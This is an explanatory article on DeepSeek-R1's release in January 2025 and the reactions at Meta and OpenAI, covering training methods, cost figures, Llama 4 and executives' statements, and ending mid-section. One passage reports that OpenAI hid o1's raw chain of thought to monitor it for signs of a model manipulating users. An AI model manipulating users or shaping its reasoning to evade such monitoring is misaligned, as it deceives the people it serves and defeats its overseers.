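# How Western AI lab leaders and staff reacted to DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025

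## What DeepSeek released and where the Western labs stood in January 2025

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, a technique that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had introduced to the public four months earlier with its o1 model. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched o1 at mathematics and competitive programming. DeepSeek made it free for anyone to download. By the end of the month, DeepSeek's app had replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, the chipmaker Nvidia had lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft had responded publicly.

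DeepSeek was small next to these companies. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade, set up the lab in 2023, and the fund's co-founder Liang Wenfeng runs it, Platformer's *Four big reasons to worry about DeepSeek* reported at the time. Second Thoughts' essay *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, published shortly after the release, cites a reported staff of 100 to 150 engineers.

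### Reasoning models

To build a chatbot, developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Most chatbots of 2024, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered questions straight away. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, sometimes pages long, in which it tries an approach, checks the result and starts again if the check fails. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks, and after each round they adjust the model to make whatever led to right answers more likely.

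The gain was clearest on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average and o1 solved 74%, according to OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more thinking time per question. Companies therefore had new uses for compute (computing power) beyond pretraining, which they had only begun to exploit. In an essay from the end of January, quoted by Second Thoughts, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that R1 was possible because the field was at this early point, when several companies with a strong pretrained model could add the reasoning stage cheaply.

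### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek published V3, a strong pretrained model, in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. V3 has a "mixture of experts" design, which splits much of the network into small sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion parameters and needs much less computation. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had made less capable to comply with US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Pretraining took less than two months.

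To turn V3 into a reasoning model, DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning and nothing else. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set out the procedure. For each problem the model writes 16 answers. A program marks every one, with a reward for the correct result and another for laying out the reasoning in the required format. The training algorithm then compares each answer's reward *r* with those of its group of *G* answers:

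$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive score *A* more likely and answers with a negative score less likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and that only correctness counts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A problem that the model gets right all 16 times, or wrong all 16 times, provides no training signal. The method saves compute by comparing answers within the group, whereas the older standard algorithm needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer should do.

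The resulting model, R1-Zero, had no human-written solutions to imitate at this stage. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer during training, and late in the run it began to use the word "wait" often when going back over its work. Its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought.

To make R1, the tidied version, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's pretrained base on a few thousand readable worked examples, then ran reinforcement learning again with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model, added some 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other ordinary tasks, and fine-tuned the base on all 800,000 or so. A last round of reinforcement learning combined checkable problems with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek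 then used the same samples to train six much smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation.

### R1 against o1

The comparison that Guo and colleagues published looks like this on three of its benchmarks, with V3 added to show how much the reasoning training contributed:

| Benchmark | V3 | R1 | o1 |
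|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |

The jump from V3 to R1 is much firmer evidence than the close results between R1 and o1. The team copied o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports instead of running the tests itself, because access to OpenAI's service from mainland China was difficult. R1's lead on the AIME is 0.6 points, about a tenth of one question on a 15-question paper. MATH-500's problems had been public for years, and Guo and colleagues concede that their filter for leaked test questions would miss a paraphrase.

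Early users mostly placed R1 a little lower than the table does. In a round-up of reactions quoted by Second Thoughts, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the quality of R1's output "still a notch below o1". On 24 January, R1 tied for first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek itself said it was no great advance on V3 in software engineering.

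### What open weights allow

A model's weights are the learned parameters described above. OpenAI keeps o1's weights private, so customers send their questions to OpenAI's servers, on terms that OpenAI sets and can change. With open weights, customers can copy the model onto their own machines and keep using it without anyone's permission.

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT License, a permissive software licence, and told users in its announcement to "Distill & commercialize freely!" Researchers can study the model's internals, and companies can build products on it without paying DeepSeek. Anyone can also train it further, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge could compromise its built-in safety protections. DeepSeek cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

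DeepSeek published R1's weights and an unusually detailed paper but did not release the training data, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The announcement therefore overstated the release when it called R1 "fully open-source". The full model takes up about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, so it needs a server with several high-end chips and won't run on a laptop. People could instead run the distilled models at home, the smallest of which has 1.5 billion parameters.

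### The $5.6 million figure

Much of the alarm in January was over the claim that DeepSeek had trained its model for about $5.6 million. DeepSeek gave that figure in its V3 report, a month before it released R1, and calculated it by multiplying hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The table compares it with the corresponding figures for R1, which DeepSeek published later.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
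|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1 total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek's figures for training V3 are consistent with each other. It reported 180,000 chip-hours for each trillion tokens, and 14.8 trillion tokens at that rate take 2.664 million hours. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, did the same calculation and got a cost of about $5.3 million for pretraining. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) instead used general formulas for how much computation a model of a given size and data set should need, and estimated about 2.5 million hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek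 reported. The reported figure is therefore credible for what it covers. V3 also looks less surprising, since its training took about as much computation as existing theory implied.

The $5.6 million figure covers the cost of renting chips for one successful training run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the total excludes earlier research and test experiments. It also leaves out salaries, failed runs and the cost of buying the chips. Renting those 2,048 chips for a whole year at $2 an hour would cost about $36 million, and a lab developing a new model needs machines for far longer than the final two months. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whose analysis Second Thoughts cites, estimated that V3's full cost was much higher than $5.6 million. The figure is therefore not comparable to an American company's annual spending on AI, which covers far more than one training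 run.

DeepSeek gave no figure for R1 itself until September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper with a total of $294,000 in its supplement. That figure covers only the reasoning stage and comes on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* made clear. CTV News reported it as what R1 cost to train, which a reader could easily take to mean the whole model. The chip-hours in the supplement's table are consistent with the hardware, since 512 chips running for 198 hours comes to about 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, and the same chips running for 80 hours comes to about 41,000 for R1. The table has no line for DeepSeek's earlier trial runs on a smaller model. Together, V3 and R1 come to about $5.9 million in chip rent. In January, Mowshowitz estimated that the whole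 job of developing R1 once V3 existed cost in the low millions, possibly as much as $10 million.

### Where the Western labs stood

OpenAI was ahead, and it charged for access to its reasoning models. VentureBeat reported that the full version of o1 went first to paying ChatGPT subscribers in December 2024. An expanded version came with a new plan at $200 a month (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*). People on the free plan had no reasoning model until OpenAI launched o3-mini (OpenAI, 2025). *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that developers paid $60 per million output tokens for o1, compared with $2.19 for R1.

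OpenAI also hid o1's chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary instead. In September 2024, it explained that it wanted to be able to monitor the raw reasoning, for instance for signs that a model was manipulating a user. That works only if nobody trains the reasoning to look presentable, and OpenAI did not want to show users such unpolished text. It also listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. R1 showed its full chain of thought, and many users enjoyed reading it. DeepSeek had given the Western labs two months' notice that something like R1 was coming when it released a preview, R1-lite, in November that also showed its reasoning. *Reasoning Revealed* described R1-lite as comparable to OpenAI's early o1-preview on several tests.

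OpenAI had stronger models on the way. On 20 December 2024 it previewed o3 and the smaller o3-mini. The programmer Simon Willison, who live-blogged the event, noted a chart showing o3 at 96.7% on the AIME. Quartz reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said there that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January. R1 therefore cannot have been why OpenAI built o3-mini or first chose that date.

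Google had released an experimental reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December. It released another, very cheap one in January, days before the market fell, and Platformer wrote that "no one cared at all". Anthropic and Meta had no reasoning model on the market. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, told Second Thoughts that one could assume almost every lab had a model of o1's level internally. He may well have been right, but outsiders could not check.

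Meta had led the Western labs in open weights with its Llama models. In Second Thoughts' judgment, DeepSeek's V3 had overtaken Llama 3.3 as the leading open model before R1 came out, while Meta was still preparing Llama 4. R1 added a reasoning ability that no Llama model had.

### Timeline, 20 to 31 January 2025

The reaction took a week to build. V3's cost figure had been public since December and DeepSeek's app had been available since 10 January, but share prices fell only after a weekend in which the app rose rapidly in the charts.

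- 20 January: DeepSeek releases R1 and the six distilled models.
- 26 January: DeepSeek's app takes first place among free apps in Apple's US App Store, up from 31st a couple of days earlier, according to Economy Middle East. Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) puts this on the 27th. The investor Marc Andreessen calls R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and the label sticks.
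- 27 January: Nvidia's shares fall 17%, the largest one-day loss of value for any US company up to then, as NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* reported. The Nasdaq index drops 3.1%, and the chipmaker Broadcom loses more than 19%, by the figures in Fortune (2025). President Trump speaks of a "wake-up call" for American companies, a remark that gave DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) its headline. Altman calls R1 "impressive" and promises better models.
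- 29 January: Amodei publishes his essay, which argues for stricter chip export controls. OpenAI says it has seen signs that DeepSeek trained on its models' outputs. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft discuss DeepSeek on earnings calls, and Microsoft adds R1 to its cloud service.
- 31 January: OpenAI launches o3-mini and opens it to free users.

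## Meta: the reported war rooms and what became of Llama 4

The first public sign of alarm inside Meta was an anonymous post on the workplace forum Blind around 23 January, which described panic in the generative AI group, the division that built Llama. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek puts pressure on Meta with open source AI models*, the poster claimed that DeepSeek's V3 had already beaten the unreleased Llama 4 on benchmarks, that R1 was causing even more trouble, and that engineers were working frantically to analyse and copy DeepSeek's methods. The poster was also angry that one department head supposedly earned more than DeepSeek's whole training budget, and that a group Meta had meant to keep small and technical had swollen as staff rushed to join the AI trend. Dwayne Cubbins of TechIssuesToday, who wrote about the post at the time, noted that the poster saw a "too many cooks"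 problem, with conflicting priorities in the engineering and product teams.

Fortune (2025) describes Blind as an anonymous app for verified employees, so the poster very probably worked at Meta. But Meta employed over 74,000 people at the end of 2024, according to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), and readers could not tell whether this one worked on Llama or had seen its test results. January was also a bad month for morale, because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff that he would cut about 3,600 jobs based on performance. The pay comparison doesn't prove waste either, since it compares a manager's salary with the cost of renting chips for a single training run. The post is good evidence that somebody at Meta was alarmed, but weak evidence of how Llama 4 was doing.

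### The four war rooms

Better-sourced reporting followed on Sunday 26 January, when The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms", teams assembled to deal with something urgent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) covered the story and gave its sourcing in Fortune's *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers*. The Decoder identified the Meta spokesperson as Jon Carvill.

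| What The Information reported | Who said so |
|---|---|
| Two teams would work out how DeepSeek had cut the cost of training and running its models, so that Meta could do the same for Llama | One anonymous Meta employee |
| A third team would try to find out what data DeepSeek had used for training | Anonymous, with no separate source in Fortune's summary |
| A fourth team would consider restructuring Llama along DeepSeek's lines | Anonymous, with no separate source in Fortune's summary |
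| Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model could outperform even the next Llama | Two anonymous employees with direct knowledge of Meta's efforts to catch up |
| Meta had routinely evaluated competing models ever since it formed the generative AI group | Carvill, on the record |

Oldham's warning is the most striking item, but it reached the public second-hand. It was also a forecast, and more cautious than the claim on Blind that V3 had already won. Oldham's job was to provide the computers Meta uses to train its models, so he was well placed to judge DeepSeek's costs but perhaps less so to judge an unfinished model.

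Carvill did not deny any of this. "We regularly evaluate all competitive models in our development process," he told The Information, and added that Meta was excited about the coming release of Llama 4. His statement is consistent with the report, since a company can routinely test every rival's model and still set up four special teams for one of them.

The Blind post and The Information's story agree, but the same employee could have been behind both. Other reporting gives them some support. An unnamed Meta employee told the Financial Times that the main frustration was "Why didn't we come up with this first?", a remark Tangermann repeated in *Zuckerberg Convening Huge “War Rooms”*. The Information had reported on 30 December that senior researchers at Meta and OpenAI took an interest in V3 almost as soon as it appeared. On 29 January it reported that Meta was considering DeepSeek's models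 for its advertising products, despite having spent two years developing Llama.

### LeCun, Zuckerberg and the case for calm

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a post on Meta's social network Threads that people were drawing the wrong lesson. He said open models were overtaking closed ones, and that this mattered more than any contest between China and the United States. According to The Decoder's summary of his argument, DeepSeek had benefited from research others had published, and others could now benefit from the new ideas DeepSeek had published. LeCun called this "the power of open research and open source".

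LeCun was right about the exchange of ideas, but "overtaking" went too far, since R1 only roughly matched o1 and OpenAI had already shown o3. The argument also offered little comfort to the people building Llama, because the open model that had caught up with OpenAI came from another company. LeCun wasn't on the Llama team. He had helped to create Meta's research arm, FAIR, and Meta set up a separate generative AI team in 2023, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*. His post therefore defends open research but isn't evidence of the Llama team's mood.

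The New York Times (2025) reported on 29 January that Meta engineers felt vindicated by DeepSeek's success. This need not contradict the reports of war rooms. An engineer who had defended releasing models freely for years could feel that DeepSeek had proved the point and still be dismayed that the proof had not come from Meta.

Zuckerberg spoke to investors the same day. The Japan Times (2025) noted that he had praised DeepSeek on Joe Rogan's podcast in early January, before R1 came out. When a Goldman Sachs analyst asked how open release would pay off, Zuckerberg compared Llama to Meta's server designs. After Meta published those designs, other companies adopted them and suppliers standardised on them, which lowered prices for everyone, including Meta. He expected chipmakers and developer platforms to tune their products for Llama in the same way.

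That argument works only if everyone builds on Llama. If developers settle on DeepSeek, suppliers will tune their products for DeepSeek, and Meta will have paid to train Llama without getting the savings. Zuckerberg raised this danger himself. He predicted that one open-source standard would emerge worldwide and said "it's important that it's an American standard". He added that the news about DeepSeek "has only strengthened our conviction that this is the right thing".

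An analyst from JPMorgan then asked about DeepSeek directly. Zuckerberg answered that it had done "a number of novel things" that Meta was "still digesting", and that it had made "advances that we will hope to implement in our systems". He described this as normal for the industry, where everybody learns from each launch. He did not mention any war rooms, but his answer confirmed on the record the substance of The Information's story from three days earlier, that Meta was studying DeepSeek's methods and meant to use them.

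### The $65 billion plan

On 24 January, two days before The Information reported on the war rooms, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025 on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment. The Decoder nevertheless presented the plan as Meta's answer to DeepSeek, and suggested that Zuckerberg and LeCun had timed their posts to counter the rumours from Blind.

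The evidence for that is thin. Meta had spent $14.8 billion on such equipment in the last quarter of 2024, or about $59 billion a year, so the plan was not far above its existing rate of spending. If Zuckerberg was responding to anyone that week, it was at least as likely to be OpenAI, which had announced its $500 billion Stargate data-centre project a few days earlier. The plan also covered more than models like Llama. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors that most of the money would go to the core business, which is mainly advertising.

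Investors wanted to know whether DeepSeek had made such spending unnecessary. Zuckerberg thought it was "probably too early to really have a strong opinion", but he expected to need the equipment anyway, for two reasons. First, a company that spends less on pretraining can put the savings into longer reasoning on each question. Second, Meta serves billions of people, which is expensive however cheaply it trained the model. The second reason is weaker, because DeepSeek had also cut the cost of running a model, and The Information reported that Meta's own teams were studying how. Zuckerberg acknowledged that he might be wrong. Meta still raised its spending forecast for the year, which by October had reached between $70 billion and $72 billion, CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025) reported.

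### Mixture of experts

The technique at the centre of the Llama 4 story is mixture of experts, the design with which V3 and R1 send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, or "experts". Llama models up to Llama 3 were dense, which means that every token passes through all of the model's parameters. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small router learns which experts to use. It scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the *K* experts with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs:

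$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } K} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here *x* is the list of numbers that represents the token, *E<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the output of expert *i*, and *g<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the weight that the router gives to that expert. All the other experts stay idle for that token. Developers do not assign one sub-network to law and another to chemistry, though the word "expert" misleads people into thinking so. The division of labour develops as the router and experts are trained, and it often makes little sense to people.

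The design can greatly reduce the computation needed for training. A common rule of thumb estimates that computation as six times the number of parameters used per token, multiplied by the number of tokens. The largest Llama 3 model used all 405 billion of its parameters on each of about 15 trillion tokens, while V3 used 37 billion on each of 14.8 trillion. By this rule, Llama 3 needed about 11 times as much computation as V3, and The Decoder reported that it took about 11 times as many chip-hours. The estimate is rough because it ignores differences in chips and software, but it suggests that the design accounts for most of the gap that embarrassed Meta.

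One drawback of a mixture-of-experts model is that a server must hold all of it in memory, including idle experts. The router may also send too many tokens to a few experts and leave the others poorly trained, so developers have to add a way to balance the load. Llama's following consisted largely of outside developers, who generally find dense models simpler to fine-tune and build into their own apps.

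### Llama 4 arrives

By April, Meta had postponed Llama 4 at least twice, The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the matter. One reason was that the model had fallen short of Meta's hopes on benchmarks, particularly in reasoning and mathematics. Meta also worried that it was worse than OpenAI's models at spoken conversation. *Meta nears release of new AI model Llama 4 this month* (Priyanka.G, 2025), Reuters' summary of the report, added that The Information expected at least one version to use mixture of experts and to borrow other technical features from DeepSeek.

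Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April. Both were mixtures of experts, and neither was a reasoning model. Meta held back the largest model, Behemoth, which was still in training. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters for each token, according to *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025). That is nearly eight times as many as V3.

The launch went badly. *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble* pointed out that Meta advertised a version that could take in 10 million tokens at once, but companies that hosted the models for customers offered only 128,000 or 328,000. Meta's head of generative AI said that it had released the models "as soon as they were ready" and that hosts would need several days to get them working properly. *Llama 4* (2025), published in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argued that the release "feels entirely lost"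 and that Meta had taken so long that no model could have met expectations.

Meta also faced accusations of cheating. Platformer's *Meta's Llama drama* said the company was "seemingly caught gaming a key benchmark" and was defending itself against claims that it had trained the models on test material. The benchmark was Chatbot Arena, where R1 had tied with o1 in January. Meta had entered a version of Maverick tuned for conversation but gave developers a different one.

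In a January 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Heath, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called Llama 4 a "disappointment" that "wasn't amazing at anything", according to Finviz.

### How much of Llama 4 came from DeepSeek

In July 2025, CNBC's *Meta's AI spending spree is Wall Street's focus in second-quarter earnings* gave the fullest account of DeepSeek's influence. Siegler quoted it at length in *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*. People familiar with the matter told CNBC that R1 had caught Meta off guard in January and led it to reconsider Llama's architecture. Executives thought they could now see how to build efficient mixture-of-experts models of their own and perhaps leapfrog OpenAI. Some generative AI staff wanted to keep Llama 4 dense, as Meta had originally planned, but they lost the argument, "due in part to DeepSeek's innovations".

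An earlier account by The Information is similar but goes back further. According to The Decoder's *Meta reportedly prepares to launch Llama 4 after delays and internal overhaul*, Meta staff had debated mixture of experts for more than a year, and DeepSeek's strong results on a small budget were a turning point. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources. Together they are fair evidence that DeepSeek settled an existing dispute over a technique Meta knew well.

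The dates complicate the claim that R1 prompted Meta to choose a mixture-of-experts architecture. On 29 January, nine days after R1's release, Zuckerberg told investors that "Llama 4 mini" had finished pretraining and that the larger model was "looking good". Developers choose an architecture before pretraining starts, so Meta may have chosen mixture of experts before R1 came out. In that case V3 is a likelier influence, since it had the same architecture and Meta's researchers noticed it as soon as it came out in December. Alternatively, Meta may have thrown away finished work and started again, which would fit the repeated delays. A restart was just about feasible for the smaller models, given that DeepSeek pretrained V3 in under two months with far fewer chips than Meta had. CNBC's sources imply a restart or something close to it, but nobody has reconciled their account with Zuckerberg's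 statement.

The link to the war rooms themselves is even weaker. One of the four teams reportedly had to consider how to restructure Llama, and Llama 4 did have a new structure, but neither CNBC nor The Information traced any particular feature of the model to that team's work.

What outsiders have pieced together about Behemoth also counts against a simple story of copying. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, believed that Meta had used a different kind of router from the usual one. In V3, as in most such models, each token goes to its *K* best experts. In "expert choice" routing, which Google introduced in 2022, each expert picks its favourite tokens instead. With *T* tokens and *E* experts, the number that each expert takes is

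$$N = \frac{K \times T}{E}$$

With 1,000 tokens, 50 experts and *K* = 2, every expert takes exactly 40 tokens, so the load is balanced and the chips stay busy. However, several experts may pick the same token while few pick others. The method also works better in training than in use, because a model writes its answer one token at a time, which leaves the experts very few tokens to choose from. According to Patel and colleagues, Meta switched to the usual method partway through training and ended up with a worse model than if it had used the usual method from the start.

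They also blamed Behemoth's attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. Comparing every token with all those before it takes about 8 million comparisons for a text of 4,000 tokens. To reduce computation, Meta cut most texts into fixed blocks. Blocks of 1,000 tokens lower the total to about 2 million, but the first token of each block can't be compared with anything before it. Some of Behemoth's layers covered the whole text, but the analysts thought there were too few of them. A model with such gaps struggles with a chain of thought that runs past the end of a block, and long chains of thought had made R1 impressive. Patel and colleagues thought Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem.

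The other problems on their list have more to do with management than architecture. Meta changed its source of training data mid-run and struggled to clean the new data, and nobody in charge chose between competing lines of research. The analysts presented this diagnosis as their belief, and Meta has not confirmed it. If they are right, Behemoth failed mostly because of decisions that Meta did not copy from DeepSeek.

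CNBC reported in December 2025 that some Meta staff were upset to find pieces of Llama's architecture in R1. Siegler went further and wrote that DeepSeek had largely distilled R1 from Llama. That is backwards, since DeepSeek had distilled R1 into Llama models.

### From Llama 4 to the reorganisation

Meta delayed Behemoth's release from April to June and then to the autumn. According to Capital Brief's summary, The Wall Street Journal reported in May that engineers were struggling to improve the model and that some staff doubted whether it was good enough to release. Senior executives were frustrated with the Llama 4 team, and SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the same report, wrote that Meta was considering "significant management changes".

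In June, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a large stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, lost control of the generative AI group. In August, Meta split its AI staff into four teams and stopped working towards a public release of Behemoth. *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* described the reorganisation as the fourth in six months. Wang's new colleagues also questioned whether Meta should keep giving away its best models.

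Most of the reporting points to Llama 4 as the immediate cause of Zuckerberg's change of course. People familiar with the matter told CNBC that its failure was a significant catalyst. The New York Times had earlier reported that he replaced key executives after the disappointing feedback in April, according to The Decoder's *Zuckerberg considered external AI systems as Meta faces setbacks in AI race*. Patel and colleagues put the "real wake-up call" earlier, when Meta lost its lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek.

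The order of events suggests that Llama 4, more than DeepSeek, led to the reorganisation. Zuckerberg kept the same people in charge through the panic of January and changed them only after they had released a poor model. DeepSeek still contributed by raising the standard that Llama 4 had to meet. CNBC's sources complained that the new models were no significant advance on open models from China, and without V3 and R1 the same release might have looked respectable. The war rooms are a sign of how seriously Meta took DeepSeek in January, but there is no good evidence that they led to the reorganisation.

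Wang's team released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a year after Scout and Maverick. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called it Meta's "most credible AI model yet".

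## OpenAI's reply: Altman's post, his researchers and the launch of o3-mini

Sam Altman responded to DeepSeek on X on the evening of Monday 27 January, a week after R1 came out and hours after Nvidia's record loss. He called R1 "an impressive model, particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", and said it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor". He wrote that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models" and would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. He also argued that compute was "more important now than ever before" to OpenAI's mission. The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* places the post on Monday night, US time. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) gives the date as 28 January because it was already Tuesday morning in India.

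### What the post claimed

Altman singled out R1's price, where DeepSeek's advantage was clearest. He said less about how good the model was, but his colleagues compared it with OpenAI's own models. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek on "an o1-level reasoning model". Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, told reporters that R1 was "on par with where we were a number of months ago", according to The Hill.

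Weil was right if he was counting from September, when OpenAI first showed o1. Customers saw a smaller gap because the full version of o1 had reached them only in December. OpenAI had been selling its best reasoning model for about six weeks when a free one roughly matched it.

Altman welcomed DeepSeek as a new competitor, but he had earlier called it "totally hopeless" for start-ups with only $10 million to compete with OpenAI, and people on social media were now ridiculing him for it (Tom's Hardware, 2025). The ridicule relied on the $5.6 million figure, which covers only one training run. DeepSeek was never a $10 million start-up, so its success did not prove Altman wrong, but it did show that a far smaller company than OpenAI could catch up with a model OpenAI had already released.

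Weil treated DeepSeek more as a Chinese rival than as a business rival. "Our mission is to make sure the U.S. wins this race," he told CNBC that Thursday, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy*.

Altman had good grounds for promising much better models, because OpenAI had already tested one, o3. VentureBeat reported the scores OpenAI gave for it in December. o3 scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, compared with R1's 71.5%. It also solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which no other model had passed 2%. But customers could not use o3 in January, and the models OpenAI released over the next week were a more mixed answer to R1.

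The first was o3-mini, on 31 January. OpenAI reported that at its medium setting it matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science, and it still recommended o1 for general knowledge. That made o3-mini roughly R1's equal. In early February, OpenAI added deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI published these scores for it on Humanity's Last Exam, a test with more than 3,000 expert-level questions:

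| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o1 | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | 9.4% |
| o3-mini, medium setting (text-only questions) | 10.5% |
| o3-mini, high setting (text-only questions) | 13.0% |
| Deep research (with web browsing and Python) | 26.6% |

Deep research scored nearly three times as high as R1, but unlike R1, it could look things up and run code while it worked, so the scores don't measure how much better its underlying model was. That distinction may not have mattered much to paying customers. OpenAI therefore kept Altman's promise better with its products than with o3-mini.

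The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* read his line about compute as disputing the idea that AI progress would become cheaper. Altman had a financial interest in the question. The Wall Street Journal reported that week that OpenAI wanted to raise another $40 billion, partly to pay for the Stargate data centres, and investors who believed that good models needed few chips would have had less reason to invest. His claim could still be true, and several of his researchers had a technical argument for it.

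### Chen's two axes

Chen made the fullest case, also on X. He wrote that DeepSeek's paper showed the lab had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Two days later, OpenAI said it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. That makes Chen's statement generous but doesn't contradict it, since a lab can work out a method for itself and still take data from someone else. Chen objected to the reaction outside the industry, which he thought "somewhat overblown, especially in narratives around cost".

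He explained that labs could now improve a model by spending more on either pretraining or the reasoning stage, which let them reach a given level of ability at lower cost. DeepSeek's figures illustrate this, although it did not publish the one for R1 until September. Pretraining V3 took about $5.3 million of chip time, and turning it into R1 took about $294,000. Multiplying the pretraining compute by ten would have cost DeepSeek another $48 million, compared with another $2.6 million for the reasoning stage. If both increases bring a similar improvement, a lab should spend on reasoning first.

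Scaling the reasoning stage gets more expensive as it grows. Once a lab spends as much on reasoning as on pretraining, another tenfold increase in either is expensive, and the lab with the most chips has the advantage again. Chen drew that conclusion and said OpenAI would "push compute aggressively into both".

OpenAI may not have pushed equally hard on pretraining and reasoning in the months that followed. In an interview for Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), published that December, Chen said that OpenAI had been "supercharging" its pretraining for the last half year and had built a new team for it. OpenAI had probably neglected pretraining while it concentrated on reasoning, and so had to rebuild its strength there from the middle of 2025.

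Chen also argued that low cost and high ability were becoming less connected. As labs got better at distillation, he wrote, a company could learn to serve a model cheaply without learning how to make a better one. This is the weakest part of his case, because cheaper tokens let a reasoning model think for longer, which can improve its answers. OpenAI's own o3-mini, released that same week, lets developers choose between low, medium and high effort. According to OpenAI, the low setting roughly matched the older o1-mini at mathematics, the medium setting matched o1, and the high setting beat o1. Anyone who can run a reasoning model at half the cost can let it think twice as long for the same money. Chen still had a point, because extra thinking helps only up to the limits of what a model has learned, and raising those limits takes new training.

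### Brown's curve, with numbers

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, argued for compute by writing that algorithmic breakthroughs and scaling were "complementary, not in competition". Breakthroughs improve the performance a lab gets from a given amount of compute, he wrote, and scaling improves performance further by adding compute.

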